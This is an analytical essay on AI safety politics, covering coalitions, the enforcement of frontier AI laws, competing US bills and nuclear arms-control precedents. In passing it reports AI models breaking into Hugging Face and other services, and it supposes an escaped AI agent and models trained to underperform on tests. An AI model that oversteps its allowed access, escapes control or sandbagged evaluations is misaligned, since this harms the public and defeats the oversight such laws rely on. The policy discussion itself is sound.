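A movement that focused only on extinction would probably stay small. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He thinks these problems all stem from a few billionaires having too much unchecked power. Sherman also wants to recruit parents and people who live near data centers, and *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes going to unions, churches and the No Kings protests against Trump.

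A coalition can bring more people to a protest. PauseAI UK organized February's London march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already does, and each supplied about half of the 300 marchers. An election involves far more people. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, though few of them may have been thinking of catastrophe.

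Leicht fears that these partners would take over, because their demands are easier to explain and to win. He would rather see separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organization that backed laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups would be harder to take over, but laws of that kind do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

Some evidence suggests that catastrophic risk gets lost among other concerns. According to the head of CeSIA, child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at a recent G7 meeting. The ministers' declaration left out loss of control but included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so other topics had not crowded out every catastrophic risk. Officials also rarely hear about loss of control in the first place, so its absence from their agenda may not mean that other concerns displaced it. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations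 consultation on AI, about 7% raised some concern about losing control, and only one used the word "takeover".

The joint submission that CeSIA refused to sign is a clearer warning. The people who wrote it mostly agreed about catastrophic risk and still left the subject out, so allies who don't share that concern would probably leave it out more readily. A coalition can guard against this by agreeing on a demand instead of a grievance. PauseAI US accepts people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they support its proposed solutions. A union might join a campaign for independent testing of frontier models because it fears for its members' jobs, and the tests would still check for dangerous capabilities. But the government might offer the union retraining money to drop the demand, so campaigners should find out before the first march whether their partners would take it.

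## Which national rules hold when companies would rather not comply?

Even if campaigners win a law that requires independent testing, a developer that is two months ahead of its rivals might skip the tests and pay the fine. The economist Gary Becker analyzed lawbreaking as this kind of calculation in 1968. On his reasoning, a rule deters a company when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

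### The price of a two-month lead

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could impose these fines from August 2026. For a hypothetical company with $60 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

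Suppose the company can protect a two-month lead by skipping a safety evaluation that the Act requires. Two months is a long time in this industry. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Nobody knows how much money such a lead is worth, so the table uses several values.

| Value of the lead | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
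|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 28% |
| $1 billion | 56% |
| $1.8 billion | 100% |
| $10 billion (two months' revenue) | No chance is high enough |

If the company thinks the lead is worth $10 billion and sees a 50% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, a third of its annual revenue, to deter it.

American fines are much smaller. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, about nine minutes' revenue for this company. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A sixty-day violation at that minimum would cost the company less than nine hours' revenue.

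A company that breaks the rules risks more than fines. Banks and hospitals might drop a supplier that is under investigation, and engineers might refuse to help break the law. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine it for refusing. If the company made a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing two months of those sales would cost it $2 billion, slightly more than the largest fine.

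A company head who expects superintelligence to decide the future may not value a lead in dollars, so a penalty in time might work better than a fine. If a developer skips a 60-day wait, the regulator could make it stop work for 120 days. The developer would gain 60 days if undetected and lose 60 overall if caught, so cheating would set it back on average once the chance of detection passed 50%. With a 180-day stop, that threshold would be one in three. The regulator wouldn't need to know what the lead was worth. But the penalty would come too late if the model did its damage during the days the developer should have waited.

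### Making companies disclose

Penalties deter companies only if someone discovers the violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed both laws and SB 315, an Illinois transparency bill. Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

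Under such a law, a company that ignores its own safety plan can face a penalty as well as embarrassment. But the company writes the plan, so it can promise very little. A weak plan weakens any law that relies on it, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislators increasingly build reporting rules on these plans. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy, which he thinks shows that a company will submit one plan for the law and keep another "for real". He still values companies' published risk reports because they often contain information that embarrasses the companies.

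SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. A company can avoid this duty by not looking hard for incidents, since it can't report what it hasn't noticed. First reports may also be incomplete. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and acknowledged only later that they had accessed four other services. OpenAI may not have known about the other four at first. Punishing every late discovery would give companies a reason to look less, so it probably makes more sense to penalize them for failing to monitor their systems and keep records.

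Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out. Suppose 50 employees know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 92%. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but a company can respond by telling fewer people. If only five know, the chance of a report is 10% without protection and 23% with it. A company can also give employees a financial reason to stay silent. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

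### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor doesn't have to wait for an employee to speak up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at the leading AI companies. But F is close to zero under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, however good the auditors are. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be endangered if even one company retreated from voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

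Auditors may go easy on the companies that hire them in order to keep their business. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would leave that incentive in place, because it would let developers pay their auditors directly as long as the pay didn't depend on the results.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. The researchers worked with the state regulator, which assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid these auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. They were 80% less likely than those under the existing system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Auditors of AI companies would have to judge things much harder to measure than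 pollution, but a regulator could assign and pay them in the same way.

Embedded evaluators would see more than visiting auditors do. They would check how a company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Evaluators have already published reports on Anthropic, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also remove them, so Amodei wants the law to require companies to admit them.

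He bases the idea on bank supervision, which has a mixed record. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses but did not force the bank to fix them quickly enough. Inspectors make violations more likely to be detected, but someone still has to act on what they find.

### Who has to prove what?

A licensing law would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. In June 2026 Amodei compared this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it carries passengers. However, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard. An order that Trump signed in June created only a voluntary process for sharing new models with the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

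Anthropic's October draft would let the government block a model, but only under strict conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes them:

- The model must threaten, foreseeably and soon, to cause over $1 billion of damage or to leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.
- The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
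- Only the Commerce Department may act, and it must persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a licensing law holds it back, while the October draft allows it to go ahead. Tests often can't settle the question, so the burden of proof would decide many of the hardest cases.

The draft borrowed language from California's laws. One of them, SB 53, uses similar figures to define the catastrophes that companies must plan for and disclose. Reserving paperwork for extreme dangers is reasonable, but the draft uses the figures to limit what the government may stop. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold, and that AI-powered fraud would not count.

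According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" in October, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Six weeks later he described the draft as a bill to stop anyone from constraining Anthropic. Amodei's November outline goes much further than the draft because it would let an agency block models that lack adequate safeguards even when no disaster is imminent.

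Licensing only the release of models would leave a large gap, because a developer could keep a model in-house and use it to build a more capable successor. A license for training would close the gap, but officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. They could instead assess whether the company's security and monitoring were good enough for the most dangerous model it might plausibly produce. If the rule covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a company could train just below the limit or find more efficient methods, so the regulator would have to revise the limit often.

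### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens, even if no regulator foresaw it. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing that it had followed the new safety rules. He and Mowshowitz both think liability is not enough by itself.

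Liability works badly for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and victims' families may have no working court to go to. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when a company's AI does limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic, courts add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Suppose an escaped AI agent did $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion. The punitive damages would be $1 billion. Companies would then have a financial reason to prevent disasters that could bankrupt them, but a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability and damage of a disaster that never happened.

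Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money was available to pay for damage and give insurers a reason to inspect their customers. Owners of American nuclear plants must carry insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund, but the same law caps their liability. An AI law might include a similar cap, which would weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given AI developers a defense against some lawsuits if a private body licensed by the state certified them. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the certifier with the lowest standards. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

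### Amodei's outline and the ban bill

Sanders and Casar would rely mainly on prohibition. The table compares their bill with Amodei's outline, the details of which come from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

| | Amodei's outline | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those of frontier developers | Those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a limit the government would adjust yearly |
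| New training | Risk assessment first; an agency may block it | Forbidden until a new department has staff and rules |
| Release | Mandatory tests; the agency may block it | Federal approval required |
| AI that improves AI | Allowed after 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides | Halted, according to Casar |
| Superintelligence | No ban | Permanent ban |
| Inspection | Evaluators inside each company | The department monitors models at every stage |
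| Regulator | A qualified agency such as CAISSI, the government's existing AI safety body | A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Main sanction | The agency blocks the model | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| Other countries | Export controls; coordination with China | Export controls; agreements to ban superintelligence |

Under Amodei's outline, companies would gain from keeping the regulator weak, because an agency without enough staff would block few models. The ban bill would instead lead them to want Congress to fund the department quickly, since training stays illegal until the department is fully staffed. They might also press for officials who would end the pause on easy terms.

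After the pause, the bill would work much like a licensing law, except for its permanent ban, which depends on a definition that is hard to apply. In the sponsors' first summary, the ban covered AI that could match human abilities "across a broad range of domains", which critics could have applied to existing models. The version they introduced covers AI that exceeds people in most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under either definition, a developer could dispute the test results or train a model to perform badly on the tests.

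Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that regulating models one by one will fail, because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would keep acting dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. Their objection applies to Amodei's outline and partly to the ban on superintelligence, since officials would have to recognize superintelligence to enforce the ban. It applies least to the temporary pause, because computing power is easier to measure than danger.

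Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in Amodei's outline would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. The ban bill would, but with greater downsides. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He is right that a pause on large models would delay some benefits, but how much delay is acceptable depends mostly on the size of the danger, which he doesn't establish.

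Some of the bill's penalties may not be credible, although they look large enough to deter anyone. Few governments would dissolve a company worth $2 trillion in which millions of people had invested their savings. Prison is more credible, because executives can't pass a sentence on to shareholders, though prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both versions will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

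### What company boards could do

A company's own rules can also restrain its leaders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

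OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman but not the support to keep him out. It gave employees little explanation, and many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that his departure endangered. A board might do better to stop one model and publish its reasons than to dismiss a popular leader. OpenAI changed its structure in 2025, but the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release.

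Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not faced such a public test. It elects most of the board, but it did not hold the company to its promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. The trustees may have agreed with the change. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is no stronger a guarantee, because members of the public can't sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest, though shareholders can.

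In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf argues that the industry should not police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. The record of both boards supports him. Neither has yet stopped an executive who wanted to go ahead, though they can help one who wants to be careful.

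### Regulatory capture

A government agency can also come to serve the companies it regulates, which political scientists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery when officials depend on companies for technical advice or hope to work for them later, or when companies write the first draft of the law. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

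AI regulation is especially exposed to industry influence, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies, used to work for them or hope to. Congress could pay officials enough to compete for these people and make them wait before returning to industry. It could also publish audit results and let courts and state governments act when a federal agency won't.

A government might use its powers to punish companies it dislikes. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei's plan has no controls on the officials who could block a model. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak. The federal government can therefore already stop a frontier developer, at least for a while. Requiring a judge's approval first would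 make that power harder to abuse, but would also slow the response to a real emergency. Congress could let an agency halt a model at once, then require the agency to justify the order in court within a few days.

### States and Washington

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025, Republicans originally proposed freezing state AI laws for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei objected because the freeze would have blocked state laws without setting a national policy to replace them.

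Later proposals offered something in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would freeze state laws for three years. In return, leading developers would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, although the company had said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. In November Amodei proposed that federal law mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

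Technology companies argue that different rules in each state are expensive to follow. This is a good reason to use the same forms and deadlines everywhere, but a weak reason to block stricter safety rules, since a developer could usually meet the strictest state's standard nationwide. A federal agency has advantages, such as access to secret intelligence about weapons. But if a new president or a captured agency stops enforcing the federal law, a company that also answers to California still has a reason to comply. Wiblin wants California to act immediately, as a stopgap until Congress does.

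### Smaller rivals and foreign ones

Safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition if every developer has to pay the same compliance cost. A cost of $50 million a year would be 0.08% of revenue for a company with $60 billion in sales and 10% for one with $500 million. Hot Air objects that Anthropic's draft defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use, while California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶.

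The low number matters less if the law also exempts smaller companies. Anthropic's June framework applied only to developers that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Congress could soften the effect on companies just large enough to be covered by funding audits through a levy that rises with revenue. But exempting every smaller competitor would leave a gap, because small companies can also build dangerous models.

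Strict national rules could also move development abroad. Hot Air cites a ranking that placed a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra, and notes that Chinese models can cost a thirtieth as much to use. A single ranking doesn't show that China has caught up, and Amodei thinks American companies are still ahead, though rarely by more than 6 to 12 months. He would protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese use of data centers in other countries, and making American models harder to steal.

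An American company would struggle to escape American rules by moving abroad. It would need to take its researchers and find enough data centers in a country that could still buy advanced chips. Congress could also apply the rules to every model sold in the United States, as the EU does in its own market, so moving would not help a company that wanted American customers. But a Chinese developer that sold nothing in America could ignore the law, and so could anyone who downloaded its models and ran them on their own computers.

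## What led governments to limit nuclear and biological weapons?

An American law can't bind a Chinese developer that sells nothing in the United States, so stricter limits on AI may eventually need an agreement between rival governments. Rivals have agreed to limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They have also failed to reach such agreements, and one government signed a ban and secretly broke it for about twenty years.

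### The Baruch Plan

For four years after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. In June 1946 it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examined the plan as a precedent for governing AI. Scientists were the first to push for international control. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiations. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but their meeting mostly left Roosevelt wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. After Hiroshima, scientists who had worked on the bomb formed campaign groups and lobbied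 Washington. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the bomb, drafted most of a plan for the State Department.

Oppenheimer's group thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread these plants across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. Countries would run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel that supposedly couldn't be used in bombs, though making such fuel later proved technically impossible.

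Baruch changed the plan before presenting it. He left mining to private companies and wanted violators punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries destroy their bombs within three months, that each punish its own violators, and that the veto stay. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended the plan's chances.

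The United States and the Soviet Union had each asked the other to go first. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, argued that the Soviets had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. Baruch's plan, he said, would make them give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it what to bomb. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and doesn't seem to have feared an arms race. Many American officials weren't afraid enough of one either, because they expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, insisted that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium. His secrecy rules prevented scientists who disagreed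 from arguing with him openly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

American public opinion worked both for and against international control of nuclear weapons. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. But public pressure also led President Truman to commit to international control before getting anything in return, while Stalin was not constrained by it in the same way.

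ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That contributed, but the order of the steps was at least as big an obstacle, because a country that was behind had to stop catching up before it knew whether the leader would disarm. The treaties that followed were all partial, and Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single world monopoly on a dangerous technology.

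Fear of the bomb didn't always lead people to favor restraint. In the late 1940s several American generals argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could arm itself with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually close to pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviets with war.

### The Partial Test Ban

By 1955 Bertrand Russell had become a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons. In July he read out a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and others, which asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Twenty-two scientists met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) reports that the meetings that followed were by invitation only, and that participants passed their ideas discreetly to their governments.

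The public was worried about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, a more immediate danger than nuclear war. In 1954 an American test of a hydrogen bomb a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and one of the crew died. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, later the head of Pugwash, calculated that the United States had greatly understated how much radioactivity its tests released, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling gathered 2,000 American scientists' signatures within two weeks for an appeal against testing. In 1959 fallout turned up in American wheat and milk, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Researchers in Missouri collected 300,000 baby teeth to see how much radioactive material children had absorbed.

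President Eisenhower saw that nuclear tests were damaging his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954, according to the National Security Archive (2003). But his officials disagreed about a ban, and he did little until the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing unilaterally. The United States and Britain joined the pause that autumn. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

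Negotiators meanwhile tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can detect from outside, but an underground test can look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By early 1963 they had come down to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, and Kennedy would have considered five. The Soviet Union offered two or three.

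Suppose 100 tremors went unidentified in a year, ten of them were illegal tests, and inspectors chose at random which ones to visit.

| Visits a year | Chance of catching at least one of ten tests | Chance of catching a single test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 20% |
| 7 | 53% | 7% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |

Inspectors would do better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Even seven visits might therefore have deterred a country from running a long series of tests, though not from running just one.

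The two sides looked close to a compromise on the number of inspections, but in July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ruled out even one because he thought it would be used for spying. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Stalin's government had faced the same problem in 1946, when inspections would have exposed how far behind it was.

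Negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. Khrushchev had rejected this idea until that month, when he agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Neither side needed inspectors to enforce the ban, and the negotiators finished the text in ten days. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to war and gave both Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to ease tensions. Private persuasion then helped overcome their distrust. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and antinuclear campaigner, carried messages between them. He also helped write the speech in which Kennedy called for a new approach to the Soviet Union, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023). Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American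 president since Roosevelt.

Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* credits groups such as Pugwash with working out a verifiable treaty through back channels. Their best-documented proposal came in September 1962, when three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested sealed automatic stations that would record earthquakes, so that few inspections would be necessary. The Soviet government showed repeated interest, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Newsletter* (1962), but the treaty didn't include the stations because they were meant to detect underground tests, which it allowed. Pugwash probably mattered more as a place where experts from both sides could explore ideas without committing their governments.

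Both governments also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s and was especially worried about China. The Soviet Union worried about West Germany. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that some cheating under a treaty would be less dangerous than unlimited testing by everyone.

The protests help explain why the treaty covered the tests that spread the most fallout. But those tests were also the easiest to detect, so the treaty might have covered the same ones without the protests. The protests had also been going on for years by 1963, so the missile crisis and the private diplomacy better explain the treaty's timing.

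Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the treaty by promising them vigorous underground testing and more money for weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, add that the treaty reduced public pressure for further agreements by removing the most visible part of the arms race. Underground testing continued for three more decades. Some tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Campaigners who use visible AI harms to win support for broader rules similarly risk losing public pressure once those harms are addressed.

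### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The test ban did not stop China, the country that worried Kennedy most, from testing its first bomb in October 1964. The superpowers then turned to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, an idea Ireland had first proposed in 1958. Both could gain from it without giving up any weapons. The Soviet Union became more willing to sign once the United States dropped a plan to share a nuclear fleet with West Germany and other allies.

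The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between two groups of countries. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire any, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they don't divert material from power stations and laboratories. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

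Before the treaty, the agency had little to inspect. By 1962 it had distributed 70 kilograms of uranium for reactors, out of more than 5,000 that the nuclear powers had pledged. The Federation of American Scientists reported that it had inspection rights in Norway, Yugoslavia, Finland and Pakistan, whose intentions worried hardly anyone at the time. Other countries could get materials and training directly from a superpower, and India was refusing agency inspections of a reactor it wanted to buy. The new treaty made inspections a condition of membership.

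Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though he was describing a possibility rather than making a careful forecast. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. But many countries would probably not have built the bomb even without the treaty, some because they relied on American protection. South Korea gave up a weapons program in the 1970s and Taiwan did so in 1988, both under heavy American pressure. That pressure might have worked without the treaty, though the two countries' membership made it easier to justify.

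India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. A country can therefore learn a good deal about nuclear technology as a member and then leave.

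Iraq violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while remaining a member. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear program that they had missed because they had checked only the sites Iraq declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with a stronger agreement that lets it visit undeclared sites, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

The nuclear states were slow to keep their side of the bargain. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until 1986, when they peaked at a combined total of about 60,000 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. The other members had no way to penalize the superpowers for those first 18 years. By 2018 the combined total had fallen to about 8,000.

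### The freeze movement and the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying new missiles that could hit Western Europe within minutes. In 1979 the NATO allies decided to station American missiles there from 1983 and to offer negotiations in the meantime. Huge protests followed in Europe. In the United States, a defense researcher, Randall Forsberg, launched a campaign for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how churches, professional bodies and unions joined the peace groups. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York.

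President Reagan rejected a freeze, but in November 1981 he offered to deploy none of the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, a proposal known as the zero option. Moscow refused, and the American missiles arrived in late 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories.

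Historians disagree about why it happened.

| Explanation | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Western armament | Moscow accepted the zero option only after the American missiles arrived | Soviet leaders denied it; they had first walked out of the talks |
| The peace movement | Allied governments under public pressure pushed Reagan to negotiate | It failed to stop the missiles, and visible protest had faded by 1987 |
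| Soviet change | Gorbachev gave up far more missiles than Reagan did | He accepted an offer that others had put on the table |

In 1992 George Bush attributed the treaty to "peace through strength", and the historian John Lewis Gaddis has taken a similar view. Wittner disagrees in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, citing denials by Gorbachev and two of his senior officials that American military power had intimidated them. Those denials are weak evidence, because former Soviet leaders would be reluctant to admit that they were frightened into a deal. But the arrival of the missiles doesn't explain the treaty by itself, since the Soviet Union reacted by leaving the talks and came back with concessions only under a new leader.

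Wittner gives more credit to the protesters. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* he finds the first signs of their influence in early 1981, when West European leaders pressed the Reagan administration to resume negotiations. History News Network's *Peace Studies Historian* goes further, claiming that the peace movement won the treaty. Many protesters didn't see it that way at the time. An American who spoke at a German Green Party conference soon after the agreement recalls in *The Nation* that the deal confused delegates, because they had lost the fight over the missiles in 1983.

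Other accounts emphasize individuals. Kieninger credits the diplomacy of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state. Reagan himself wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, unlike many of his supporters, and he needed a success after the Iran-Contra scandal. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* gives Gorbachev a lot of credit but adds that American cities and counties were increasingly boycotting nuclear weapons companies. NuclearBan.US campaigns for such boycotts, and they probably mattered less than the change of Soviet leader.

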